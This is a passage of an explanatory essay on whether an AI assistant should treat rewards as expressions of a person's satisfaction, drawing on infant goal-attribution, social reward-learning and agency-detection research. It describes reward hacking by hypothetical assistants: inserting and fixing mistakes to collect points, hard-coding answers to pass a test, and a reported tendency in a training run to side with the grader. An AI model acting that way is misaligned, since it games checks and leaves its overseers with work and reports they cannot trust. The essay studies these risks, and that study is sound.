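| Faces and hands | Absent, unless the assistant has a camera. |

The one cue that clearly survives doesn't distinguish Maria from an automatic grader, which may even respond more promptly and regularly than she does.

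Infants' bias is also broader than a prior that favours people. Animated circles trigger it, and *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* reports that five-month-olds, the youngest infants then known to attribute goals to people, also attribute them to nonhuman agents. An assistant that used only these cues might decide that the scoring program was the agent and stop searching.

The beanbag experiment suggests that the prior could instead rest on knowing what objects can't do on their own. The infants didn't need to see a face or a goal because they seem to have known that beanbags don't fly by themselves. An assistant could likewise know that satisfaction scores usually get into a file because someone enters them, and so look for that person. This is an inference from the experiment, and this knowledge would help least where a program does the scoring, since no person enters those scores.

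### Innate or learned?

The case for learning is strongest for reaching. Three-month-olds can't yet reach for objects, and in Woodward's test they look equally at both outcomes. But after two or three minutes of practice with Velcro mittens that toys stick to, they treat another person's reach as aimed at a particular toy, though only if that person wears a similar mitten. Infants who have learned to reach by themselves pass the test without training. Elsner and Adam (2021), in *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events*, find that infants of about six months look ahead to the goal of an action, but mainly when the action is familiar. On this view, infants learn what a goal is by having goals of their own, then use what they learned to understand other people.

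Defenders of an innate system reply that infants understand many actions they have never performed, such as leaping over walls. Liu and two colleagues ran five experiments with 152 three-month-olds who had no mitten training. The infants watched an actor reach over a barrier toward an object, and then reach with the barrier gone. If the object lit up when touched, the infants looked longer at a needlessly curved reach than at a straight one. If the hand stopped short and the object lit up half a second later, they looked equally long at both. Liu concludes that three-month-olds already see people as agents with goals, and that mitten training only teaches them that a reach can have an effect. Woo and colleagues add that the learning account is circular, since an infant who experiences only light, sound and movement would first have to discover its own goals.

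There is some evidence that newborns have a simpler early bias. *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze* (Beier and Spelke, 2012) reports that newborns prefer to look at faces whose eyes are directed at them, and that they follow other people's gaze in a rudimentary way. A mechanism below the cortex seems to be responsible. However, looking at faces is much simpler than thinking that people want something.

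Researchers haven't settled whether this ability is inborn or learned. Three-month-olds have had time to watch many hands, so success at that age doesn't prove that a system is inborn. Liu and colleagues state that their studies of ten-month-olds don't address where the ability comes from.

Experiments by Woo and colleagues with 117 three-month-olds suggest how the two accounts might fit together. In one experiment, the actor always touched the same toy in the same place, and the toy changed colour. "The actor wants the bear" and "the actor wants that spot" explain these events equally well, just as Maria's satisfaction and her file both explain Monday's and Tuesday's scores. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked for an average of 22.0 seconds whether the actor reached for the same toy in its new place or the other toy in the old place.

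Other infants saw events that showed whether the actor's goal was a toy or a place. If the actor had reached for the same toy in different places, the infants looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy (13.2 against 9.5 seconds). If the actor had kept reaching to one place whatever was there, they looked longer when the actor reached somewhere else (13.2 against 7.3 seconds). When the actor's hand merely fell onto a toy, the infants showed no sign of inferring a goal. The comparison with the ambiguous experiment is imperfect because the team tested those infants in a laboratory and the rest over video calls, but its additional analyses found no sign that this caused the difference in results.

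Woo and colleagues conclude that three-month-olds assume a reach has some goal but lack a strong prior about what kind of goal. By about six months, infants expect the goal of a reach to be an object. They come to expect the goal of other kinds of action, such as climbing a hill, to be a place. So infants could start with the broad assumption that actions have goals, whatever its origin, and learn the more specific priors from experience.

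A learner like Maria's assistant would be dangerous if it were as open-minded as a three-month-old. The three-month-olds settled on whichever goal stayed constant while everything else varied. In Maria's office, the reward stays tied to the file through slips and edits, so an assistant that learned the same way would favour the file. It needs something more like the older infants' prior, which favours one kind of explanation before the evidence distinguishes it from the others.

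### Beliefs and helpers

Some psychologists have credited infants with understanding beliefs as well as goals. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a well-known 2005 experiment in which 15-month-olds saw an actor leave a toy in one place and then saw the toy move while the actor was away. The infants looked longer when the actor searched the toy's new location than when the actor searched the old one. On the richest interpretation, they understood that the actor had a false belief, nearly three years before children usually pass the Sally and Anne test. On other accounts, they predicted the search from some simpler representation.

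A second line of evidence relies on where children look before an agent acts. Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds look ahead to the place where a person with a false belief will search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, twice failed to reproduce this, with 48 and then 78 children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original videos. Their team included two of the original researchers. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even in the easier trials that came before the test of false belief. This result casts more doubt on the method than on toddlers' understanding of false beliefs, because the method can't measure the beliefs of a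 child who doesn't look ahead at all.

ManyBabies, an international collaboration between infant laboratories, therefore began with something easier than false belief. According to the German Research Foundation's project page, *Is implicit Theory of Mind a robust cognitive phenomenon?*, 47 laboratories in 17 countries took part. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Participants watched an agent who either knew or didn't know where another character was hiding. Adults looked ahead to the hiding place only when the agent knew about it. According to Lucie Zimmer, whose doctoral thesis includes the study, toddlers looked ahead to it in both cases, and even more strongly when the agent didn't know.

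Zimmer thinks the videos may explain the result, because the timing differed between the two conditions and the task may have been too demanding. Other studies do find that children of this age are sensitive to what people know. Zimmer writes that if later work rules out such explanations, the result will also count against the claims about false beliefs. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply to defenders of the early findings, had already called it "very much an open question" whether infants have a rich theory of mind.

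ManyBabies has also weakened the claim that infants prefer kind characters. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet that struggled up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most six- and ten-month-olds later reached for the helper. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed that the infants had merely linked the helper with striking events, such as the climber's cheerful bounce at the top. Hamlin's reply, *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), compared the effects of the bounce and a social cue, the climber's gaze towards its goal, and found that the gaze drove the preference.

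Later replications cast doubt on the effect. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the study with Hamlin's advice, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. The much larger ManyBabies replication, *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), found evidence against the preference in the hill experiment and concluded that it is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or doesn't exist. A more recent paper, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found a preference using a different scene, in which characters help or hinder someone with a ball. It measured looking, which may be more sensitive than a single reach.

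These failures mostly don't undermine the simpler findings about goals. In both the pilot work and the warm-up trials of the ManyBabies study of knowledge, toddlers looked ahead to where an agent was going. There is therefore good evidence that very young children expect agents to pursue goals, but much weaker evidence that they keep track of what agents know or that they care how agents treat each other.

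### From actions to rewards

Even understanding goals may not involve minds at first. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues that one-year-olds explain an action by its outcome ("The chicken crossed the road to get to the other side") and later develop explanations by mental state ("It wanted to be on the other side") as a useful extension. If so, the early human bias favours explanations by goals, and a person hypothesis about Maria requires more, because it concerns what she feels.

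Infants also expect an agent to react with different emotions depending on whether it achieves its goal, according to earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite. An assistant with the same expectation would have a rough notion of satisfaction. But the agents in those experiments react to the success or failure of their own actions, whereas Maria's satisfaction is with something the assistant did.

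The infants in all these studies were also spectators. They watched a circle jump or a beanbag land, and the experimenters tested what they thought had caused it. None of the experiments rewarded infants for their own behaviour and tested whether they took the reward to be about the giver's feelings. A learner with little experience can infer an agent it has never seen from an event that needs an agent to cause it, and this finding carries over to the assistant. But after inferring that a person typed the number, the assistant would still have to infer what that person felt, and the infant studies don't show whether people are biased towards taking that step.

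## How people learn from rewards that other people give

The closest human parallel to Maria's assistant is a person whom somebody else praises, pays or punishes. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people usually respond to a scolding by asking what it means, and that they do better this way. Psychologists have often assumed instead that people learn from a scolding as they learn from pricking a finger on a thorn, by avoiding whatever came just before it.

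### Praise as a reward and praise as a message

One of their examples is Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for such sentences at first. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way.

If praise is simply a reward, like food, Allen writes short sentences to get more of it. Once the praise stops, the habit should fade, just as an animal stops taking a path that no longer leads to honey. If praise is a message, it gives Allen information about the value of what he did. Ho and colleagues use "value" as in reinforcement learning, where eating honey is rewarding and opening the jar has value because it leads to the honey. Allen learns from the mentor's praise that short sentences lead to good results. The mentor's later silence gives him no information, so he has no reason to change his mind.

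A message can also change what the learner wants. When a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, she may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships. Or she may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. Either way, she will keep sharing when he isn't there.

Messages also let the learner draw conclusions about actions he hasn't tried. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair beside the kitchen counter, where a shiny knife is lying. If the child asks why she scolded him, he can work out that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife would be wrong too. If he only connects the scolding with his surroundings, he could just as easily connect it with something irrelevant, such as the fridge.

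To learn this way, a person first has to recognise which rewards are meant as messages. When classmates burst out laughing because a boy passes gas, their laughter may reward him, but they don't mean to encourage him to do it again. Children use signals such as eye contact and the sound of their own name to tell when someone is trying to teach them. A score that arrives through Maria's file comes with none of these signals.

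Treating feedback as a message resembles de Font-Reaulx's idea of reward as evidence, except that here someone provides the evidence intentionally. The person hypothesis is slightly different because it is about what Maria experiences, whereas Ho and colleagues' learner works out what a teacher thinks of an action. A learner could understand every message perfectly and use them only to get more praise.

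### A loop that collects praise

The two readings lead to different behaviour once a task has several steps. Suppose a dog is three steps from the house. Its owner gives it a biscuit for each step towards the house and nothing for a step away.

If Fido takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was right, he walks straight in and gets three biscuits. If he wants as many biscuits as possible, he does better to step forward, step back and repeat. This earns him a biscuit every two steps for as long as he likes, and he never has to go in. Looping is better even if Fido is impatient. If a biscuit loses 10% of its value for every step he has to wait, going straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 biscuits, and looping forever is worth about 5.26.

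The owner could break the loop by scolding Fido for each step back, severely enough to cancel out the reward of the biscuit. In a larger task, though, a teacher would have to anticipate many such loops.

Maria could also create a loop by giving the assistant a point for every mistake it corrects in a draft. The assistant could add a mistake, correct it, and collect another point. This would be gaming, not tampering. An assistant that took the points to mean that Maria wants accurate drafts would have no reason to add mistakes.

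### Which learner people have in mind

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used these loops to find out what people expect of a learner. They recruited 741 people online for three sets of experiments. Most trained a virtual dog on a nine-tile grid. The dog had to take four steps along a path to a house without entering the garden, which covered four tiles.

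In the first experiment, participants saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Someone teaching a dog that maximises rewards should avoid creating profitable loops, but 36 of the 39 people in the analysis created at least one. One loop went up the path, down through the garden and back to the start, and would have earned a dog 1.20 on average. Participants also judged which mixtures of scolding and treats a dog would welcome, and a loop through the garden was counted only if the person's own judgements implied that the dog would benefit overall.

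The type of reward made little difference to whether people created a loop. When the team repeated the experiment with 80 people, 36 of the 40 who used shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits created one, as did 35 of the 40 who used only scolding and praise.

People might stop rewarding each step once a dog knows the way, which would remove the loops. The team tested this by having participants train a single dog that was programmed to improve no matter what they did. After two perfect days the dog walked the loop through the garden, and 37 participants gave it 0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, 41 participants gave it 0.19, which the team couldn't distinguish from zero. So people do cut back their rewards over time, but even then they gave clearly positive rewards for correct steps along the path.

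In the last three experiments, 540 people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Four of the six programs maximised the feedback. The other two used it to infer what behaviour the teacher wanted. Their method is related to inverse planning, but the learner is the one who acts, and the teacher's responses are the evidence.

People could teach the two inferring programs the whole task. They taught the maximisers to stay on the path, but these programs often walked up and down it collecting praise instead of going into the house. The maximisers could learn the whole task, because a simulated teacher that mainly rewarded reaching the house taught it to all six programs, but people didn't switch to that strategy. They had the least success with the programs that were best at maximising reward, and the results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy instead of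 a dog.

These experiments are stronger evidence against the reward reading than for any one kind of message. In the first experiment, 15 people marked each step as right or wrong, as the message reading predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, which neither reading predicts.

Maria's assistant is likely to get this kind of feedback. If people write their rewards for a learner that interprets them, a learner that maximises them will learn something its teachers didn't intend, even when nobody makes a typing error. Ho and colleagues had found the same problem in earlier research on robots and software agents. Human trainers created reward loops and stopped giving feedback once the learner had succeeded, so standard algorithms unlearned the task. By 2017 the most effective methods treated feedback as a comment on behaviour or as a clue to the trainer's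 goal.

### Whether learners get the message

The 2019 experiments tested teachers, and evidence about learners is more scattered. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, children earned either stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, both groups still ate more of it than children who had only been offered the vegetable. Because an experimenter handed out the stickers, both rewards came from a person, so the study can't show whether such rewards work differently from ones that don't come from a person.

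In observations of mothers and children, four- and five-year-olds often follow a rule about toys when their mother is out of the room. They seem to adopt the rule as their own when her feedback has been mild and occasional, but not when they need constant rewards and punishments to follow it. This fits the idea that children treat feedback as a message, although children who find a rule easy to accept may also need less correction.

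Work by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues discuss, provides the clearest evidence that learners consider what the person praising them thinks. When people believed that a teacher didn't know their ability, they took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. When they believed the teacher did know it, they took praise as bad news and criticism as good news. Praise from such a teacher can imply low expectations, and criticism high ones. A learner that treated praise as a fixed amount of reward would not reverse its response.

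Ho and colleagues' account also predicts that animals with little ability to infer mental states will rarely teach by reward and punishment. The limited evidence so far is consistent with this. Adult meerkats give their pups disabled scorpions to practise on, but there are few convincing reports of animals rewarding or punishing their young to teach them. Researchers who watched macaque mothers for twelve weeks found only one week in which a mother's encouraging face was followed by significantly more walking. Ho and colleagues point out that such teaching may also be hard to detect.

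### How generous someone is and how much they pay

Maria's rating of 8 depends on how satisfied she is and on how she uses the scale. Leor Hackel, Bradley Doll and David Amodio studied a similar case in *Instrumental learning of traits versus rewards* (2015), where the payment a person received depended on the giver's generosity and wealth.

MindBlog's *Brain correlates of learning character traits versus rewards* (2015) reproduces how two other researchers, Hsu and Jenkins, described the experiment's design. Participants lay in a brain scanner and played with eight partners, supposedly four people and four slot machines. In each round they chose between two people or between two machines, and the chosen partner shared some of its points. The experimenters varied the average number of points each partner had independently of the average proportion it shared, so a partner that shared a small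 proportion could still give many points.

For example, Ann has 100 points and shares 20% of them, while Ben has 30 and shares half. Ann gives 20 points and Ben gives 15, so someone who learns only from the number of points they receive will prefer Ann. If both have 50 points in the next game, Ann will give 10 and Ben will give 25. Only someone who has also learned how generous Ann and Ben are will predict this.

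Participants learned about both rewards and generosity. In a later phase, they could see how many points each partner had, and they chose partners based on past generosity. They also preferred generous partners for a new cooperative task. Hackel and colleagues concluded that people rely more on traits than on past rewards when the situation changes. The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, was involved in both kinds of learning. Learning about traits also engaged regions that people use to form impressions of others. *Context-Dependent Learning in Social Interaction* (2022) extended the comparison with four experiments in which people chose which other players to hire, and again found that impressions of traits helped people choose flexibly.

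People evidently infer a giver's generosity, which is a hidden variable, from the points they receive, without being told to. However, they had a good selfish reason to do so, because Ben's generosity predicts how many points he will give them. The experiment therefore shows that people model the source of a reward, but not that they stop wanting the reward.

### When somebody else may have caused the win

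People also adjust how much they learn from a reward when they suspect that someone has interfered with it. Dorfman and colleagues tested this in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (2019), with 80 people in one experiment and 255 in another. Participants chose between options in three environments, each with a different hidden agent that sometimes intervened. One agent caused bad outcomes, another caused good outcomes and the third caused random outcomes.

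A later version of the game takes place in the Wild West, where players choose between two mines. A robber sometimes replaces the gold in both mines with rocks. Suppose that the robber strikes 30% of the time and that a mine left alone yields gold 70% of the time. Rocks then turn up with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the robber is responsible for 0.3 ÷ 0.51, or about 59%, of them. A sensible player takes this into account when updating an estimate of how good the mine is:

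new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × P(no interference | outcome) × (outcome − old estimate)

With these numbers, finding rocks should change the estimate about 41% as much as it would if there were no robber. Finding gold should have its full effect, since the robber never leaves any. If a millionaire secretly adds gold instead, the player should learn fully from rocks and less from gold. Dorfman and colleagues' participants followed this pattern, learning more from good outcomes when the hidden agent was hostile and more from bad outcomes when it was kind.

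Using this knowledge seems to be harder than having it. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, Alexandra Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) had 90 people aged 7 to 25 play the mining game and asked them after each round whether the hidden agent had intervened. At all ages, the answers matched the way the game worked. The researchers then compared seven models of how the players learned, scoring each by the probability that it described more people in a group than any other model did. Models that discounted the hidden agent's interventions scored highest for adults (0.75) and adolescents (0.89). For children aged 7 to 12, the highest score went to a simple model that learned from every outcome in the same way (0.98). The children knew about the robber but still counted the robber's rocks against a good mine.

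Maria's assistant could have the same gap. It might correctly explain that a score of 10 came from an edited file and still learn from the 10 as usual.

The game also differs from Maria's office in what the learner is trying to learn. The players wanted to learn about the mines, so they discounted the robber's effect on the rewards, whereas Maria's assistant should learn about the person and discount the equipment's effect. The experimenters told the players which agents existed, so the results don't show that people look for a mind behind a reward when nobody has mentioned one.

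### Do models of social learning need minds?

In *Learning from other minds* (2021), Natalia Vélez and Hyowon Gweon criticise models that reduce another person's behaviour to a cue that predicts reward. Such a model needs repeated experience to learn what a cue is worth, whereas people can draw wide-ranging conclusions from a single observation. Vélez and Gweon argue that a model of social learning should describe how people's hidden mental states cause their visible actions, and that even young children learn from others with a model of this kind.

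The argument against such priors is that simple reward learning already predicts much of what people do. In *DAT1 Polymorphism Determines L-DOPA Effects on Learning about Others’ Prosociality*, 200 people decided in each of 20 rounds how much money to transfer to a partner. Those with a prosocial partner gradually transferred more and those with a selfish partner less, and the two groups differed from about the ninth round. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in transfers once other effects were set aside. A standard reinforcement learning model that did not represent what the partner wanted predicted the behaviour adequately.

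But this game can't easily separate the two explanations. If transfers pay off when partners are generous, a player who tracks only money will behave much like one who tracks character. Maria's scores on ordinary days have the same problem. A good fit therefore shows that reward learning is enough to explain behavior in this task, but not whether people also thought about their partner.

Experiments that do separate them find that people use both. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* describes how people form attitudes to others by trial and error, for example by choosing a lunch companion who turns out to share food. In *The Importance of Interaction*, Loken, Hackel and Amodio (2018) found that rewards influenced people's choices beyond the effect of their impressions of someone's character, but only when people had received the rewards in direct interaction, not when they had just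 watched. This complicates copying a person-favouring prior from people, because the assistant always receives its rewards through direct interaction.

Brain imaging has also found that praise and smiles activate some of the same regions as money, which seems to favour a single system for all rewards. Ho and colleagues answer that the brain could first work out what a smile means and then store the result in the same form as any other reward, so the imaging results fit both accounts. People also like approval for its own sake, so praise can both inform people and reward them.

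### When the caregiver leaves

A learner that has adopted a teacher's values should be able to keep acting on them without the teacher. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates a child and a caregiver to study how this could work. The child moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 for each step forward, and the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver leaves for good.

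After the caregiver left, an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square, because walking now brought only negative rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second neural network, which they trained to predict the caregiver's reward from the learner's situation and action. When the caregiver left, this prediction replaced the missing reward. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

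The second network also helped when the researchers moved learners from the one-obstacle grids they had trained on to harder grids with five obstacles. A learner that continued to train on its predicted rewards did significantly better than one that stopped learning when the caregiver left. Over ten runs, its results did not differ significantly from those of a learner that still received real rewards. This is probably because recognising a green square is easier than planning a route to it, so the predicted rewards remained correct where the old routes failed.

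In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's way, and the learner could carry it aside. The learner kept helping in new grids after the caregiver left.

When the second network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the learner walked in circles that earned a high predicted reward. As this reward rose, the learner reached the green square less often. It was maximising a prediction that had replaced the caregiver, and the quality of that prediction depended on the network's training.

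The simulation shows that a learned reward can carry over to new obstacles, but the goal was always the same green square. The network doesn't model the caregiver as someone with feelings or intentions. It predicts which situations bring reward, and it would keep predicting the same rewards if the caregiver changed her mind. The learner also couldn't interfere with the caregiver's signal, so a person hypothesis and a record hypothesis never recommended different actions.

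Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out a related weakness in their learner. A real caregiver would probably praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, because the learner's part of the job would then be done. The learner would conclude that moving boulders is the goal, unless it could infer that the caregiver approved only because the other player needed to get past.

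## When the prior finds minds that are not there

In the experiments on praise and payment, a person gave the reward, or the researchers told participants that one did. A prior that favours people will also operate when nobody is behind the reward. Over-attribution means inferring a mind, or a mental cause, where there is none. Maria's assistant could do this in three ways.

The prior could lead the assistant to attribute a mind to something that has none. If a program scores the reports by counting spelling mistakes while Maria is on holiday, the assistant may conclude that the program likes tidy prose. The assistant could also attribute to a real person an experience she didn't have. If Maria types 8 because she wants to go home, it may conclude that she was delighted. It could also explain a score by the wrong person's experience. If Maria's colleague Tom does the scoring for a week, the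 assistant may revise its opinion of Maria's taste.

The practical results differ. An assistant that wants to please a program wastes effort on it and might object to its removal. After the misread 8, Maria gets more reports of a kind she never liked, and after Tom's week she gets reports written for Tom. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a common source of such misreadings among people. Someone who assumes that other minds resemble their own may steer a friend into situations that they would enjoy but the friend would not.

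Psychologists have mostly studied cases where people perceive a mind when there is none at all, because a famous theory predicts that people are especially prone to this error.

### Boulders and bears

In 1980 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that religious belief is a by-product of a habit of mistaking ambiguous things for human-like agents. The habit would have evolved because the opposite mistake can do more harm. A walker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses a little time, but may lose much more by failing to recognize a real bear. If the second mistake is 100 times as bad, the walker should run whenever the chance of a bear is above 1 in 101. At a chance of 2%, the walker should run even though 49 out of 50 such alarms are false.

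The psychologist Justin Barrett later named the supposed mechanism the hypersensitive agency detection device. In Barrett's version, the device only registers that some agent is present, and people then use theory of mind to attribute beliefs and desires to that agent. Barrett also expected the device to be more active when people are in danger. *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2017) contrasts this with Guthrie's view that people always try a human explanation first, because other people matter most to them. Guthrie's version is close to a person-favouring prior.

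The argument from the consequences of errors justifies actions better than beliefs. A walker can run from a 2% chance of a bear without thinking a bear is probably there, and Maria's assistant could write considerately for a possible reader without recording that the reader was pleased. So the theory needs separate evidence that people perceive too many agents.

### Tests of the theory

If people have an agency detection device that danger activates, frightened people should detect more agents that aren't there. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested this in six experiments with 233 people. They used threatening pictures, horror music or a virtual walk through a dark basement to frighten participants. The participants had to spot a walking figure among moving dots, judge whether geometric shapes were moving on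 purpose, or listen for a voice in white noise.

The threat did not make people significantly more inclined to report an agent in any of the six experiments. In five of them, participants leaned towards answering that no agent was there. In the sixth, which used shapes, they saw intention in 55% of the clips with random movement, but their overall lean towards intention was close to zero.

People reported agents in 26.1% of the trials that contained none, so the mistake is common. But anyone who has to guess will make mistakes in both directions, and a hypersensitive device should bias those mistakes towards reporting agents. Maij and colleagues warn that their threats were mild and unrelated to the dots or the voices, so stronger fear might still have an effect.

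Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, tested whether people detect more agents when the agents themselves are the threat. Their 199 participants explored a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and pressed a button whenever they detected a being, although the forest contained none. Participants told that the beings were hostile averaged 4.89 detections, compared with 3.08 for those told that they were neutral. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060), but a further test did not show that it was negligible, and more anxious people reported more beings. Threat may therefore have a small effect on detection.

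Whatever the instructions, 65% of participants pressed the button at least once. Most of their reports involved sounds, and some people mistook their own virtual footsteps for someone else's. An assistant could make a similar mistake if one of its own scripts changed Maria's score file and the assistant took the change as a sign of her mood.

### Expecting company

Andersen argues that the brain weighs hypotheses roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, so people detect absent agents when they strongly expect agents and the evidence is poor. Someone whose shoe bumps into something in the dark will probably experience a snake if they are in a snake pit and a stone if they are in a quarry. This account explains false detections without a special device for detecting agents.

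*Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection* (Szymanek, Homan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Andersen and colleagues varied people's expectations of meeting other beings in a virtual forest. They told one group that it had a 95% chance of meeting at least one being, and told the other group 5%. The first group detected more beings. Mist also increased detections, but by much less.

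Szymanek and colleagues then tested hearing. They told 119 blindfolded people that either 75% or 25% of the recordings contained a voice, when half did. People who expected more voices were more willing to report one, especially when the recordings were noisy. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, found the same with 74 people who looked for a walking figure among moving dots. The two groups differed most in the noisiest displays. Overall, though, noise made people more reluctant to report a walker, the opposite of what "better safe than sorry" predicts.

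These last two experiments measure people's answers, so some participants may just have said yes more often when they were unsure. Guessing the purpose of the study also made a difference, as expectations had no detectable effect on the 26 people in the walker study who had done so by halfway.

Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, conclude that the detection device has gained no supporting evidence in almost 30 years. They think people turn to minds deliberately, and with some effort, when something important happens, such as a drought, and no simpler cause explains it. Once people have a better explanation of the weather, they have less need to attribute it to a mind.

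If Andersen is right, a person-favouring prior would produce over-attribution by design, because it gives the assistant a strong expectation of people that ordinarily determines its conclusions. Willard and Russell-Wilks's account is more encouraging, if it carries over to machines. An assistant that understood how a program calculated its rewards would have fewer unexplained rewards to attribute to people.

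### Blaming someone for a bad score

People also look for an agent more readily when things go badly. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, Morewedge (2009) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants judged whether their partner was a human or a computer. They chose "human" more often when the offers were unusually stingy than when they were unusually generous, even if a human partner had no money at stake.

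In later experiments, participants knew they were equally likely to win or lose the gambles. They were still more likely to think another participant had influenced the result when they lost than when they won. This counts against the idea that people merely look for an agent behind whatever they find improbable.

Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, an account for general readers, gives the example of people who lose an important file and may feel that the computer is out to get them, but who rarely credit anybody when a file is easy to find. This asymmetry seems to start early. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, report that six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome but not when it caused a good one.

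An assistant with this bias would misjudge Maria even if it never imagined a person who wasn't there. Suppose she gives four 3s and four 8s, which average 5.5. The assistant attributes all the 3s to her but attributes two of the 8s to a software default. It calculates her average as (4 × 3 + 2 × 8) ÷ 6, or about 4.7, so it thinks she is harder to please than she is. These studies didn't test AI systems, so it is only a guess that a language model might pick up the pattern from human writing.

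### When a program gives the reward

Maria types her scores herself, but many of the rewards in current training come from programs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had used largely rule-based rewards to train its R1 model to reason. One program checked the model's answers to mathematics problems against known answers, and another ran its code against test cases. Moonshot AI, also in China, reported in July 2025 that its Kimi K2 model had learned both from such checks and from its own judgments of its answers against written criteria. Automated graders also scored the o3 training run in which Højmark and colleagues found a growing tendency to side with the grader.

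Suppose that 1,000 rewards reach an assistant, 50 of them from people and 950 from automatic checks. These numbers are invented. The assistant has a detector that correctly flags 90% of the rewards from people and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

rewards from people: 50 × 0.9 = 45 flagged

rewards from automatic checks: 950 × 0.1 = 95 flagged

The assistant attributes 140 rewards to people and is right about 45 of them, or 32%. Its detector is still quite good, since 90% of its attributions to people would have been right if people and programs had each supplied 500 rewards. It does badly here because people give so few of the rewards. The odds that a reward came from a person start at 1 to 19. When the detector attributes a reward to a person, those odds rise ninefold to 9 to 19, so a program is still the more likely source.

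A prior that favours people makes things worse if the assistant applies it to the source of each reward. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that a reward came from a person. If the detector does not fire, this favours a program by 9 to 1, but the odds of a person only fall to about 111 to 1. The assistant therefore attributes all 1,000 rewards to people and is correct for 50 of them.

This is another reason to put the prior on the goal rather than on the cause of the reward. Even then, the assistant will learn very little about what satisfies people from the 950 automatic rewards, and they may weaken its aim of satisfying them. According to *Social drives 1*, a brain soon unlearns a desire that fails to predict reward. Byrnes is writing about brains, which never stop learning, but long training on automatic checks could have a similar effect. If thinking about a reader never improves a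 score on a coding test, training does nothing to preserve the habit.

### The programmer behind the check

One could reply that somebody wrote the check for a purpose. On this view, all 1,000 rewards come from people, and the detector was right in the 95 cases counted as mistakes.

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a circle, and nearly everyone described it as a human drama, with emotions such as jealousy and anger. Many researchers have cited this as a case of people attributing minds to things that have none. Willard and Russell-Wilks disagree. They argue that viewers detected the minds of Heider and Simmel, who had designed the movements to look like those of agents.

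The reply also leads to good behaviour in some cases. Suppose Priya, a programmer, wants a function that sorts lists, and writes a check that tries it on three lists. The assistant could pass by storing the three correct answers, and would have no reason not to if passing were its whole goal. But if it asked what Priya wanted the check to encourage, it would write a function that sorts any list.

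However, under the person hypothesis the reward is about something a person experiences, and Priya may be asleep when the check runs. It may run a million times without her ever seeing a result. In that case, the reward can't reflect her satisfaction at that moment. At best it is evidence of what she intended when she wrote the check, or of how she would feel if she looked at the code. A reward could reasonably be about either of these, but both change the hypothesis.

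Priya's mistakes also recur more often than Maria's. Maria occasionally hits the wrong key, but if Priya's check expects 41 when the right answer is 42, it will reward 41 every time. An assistant that simply expects rewards to match Priya's wishes would see more contrary evidence in an hour than Maria could produce in years, and that evidence would soon outweigh even a prior of a million to one. The assistant would have to allow for errors in the check, as the refined person hypothesis allows for Maria's slips.

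It is often unclear whose intention the assistant should look for. Priya wrote the check, her manager may have decided to use it in training, and a customer will run the code. If a language model wrote the check, perhaps nobody intended that particular test, although somebody asked for tests. The reply may therefore replace the mistake of finding a mind in a program with the mistake of choosing the wrong person.

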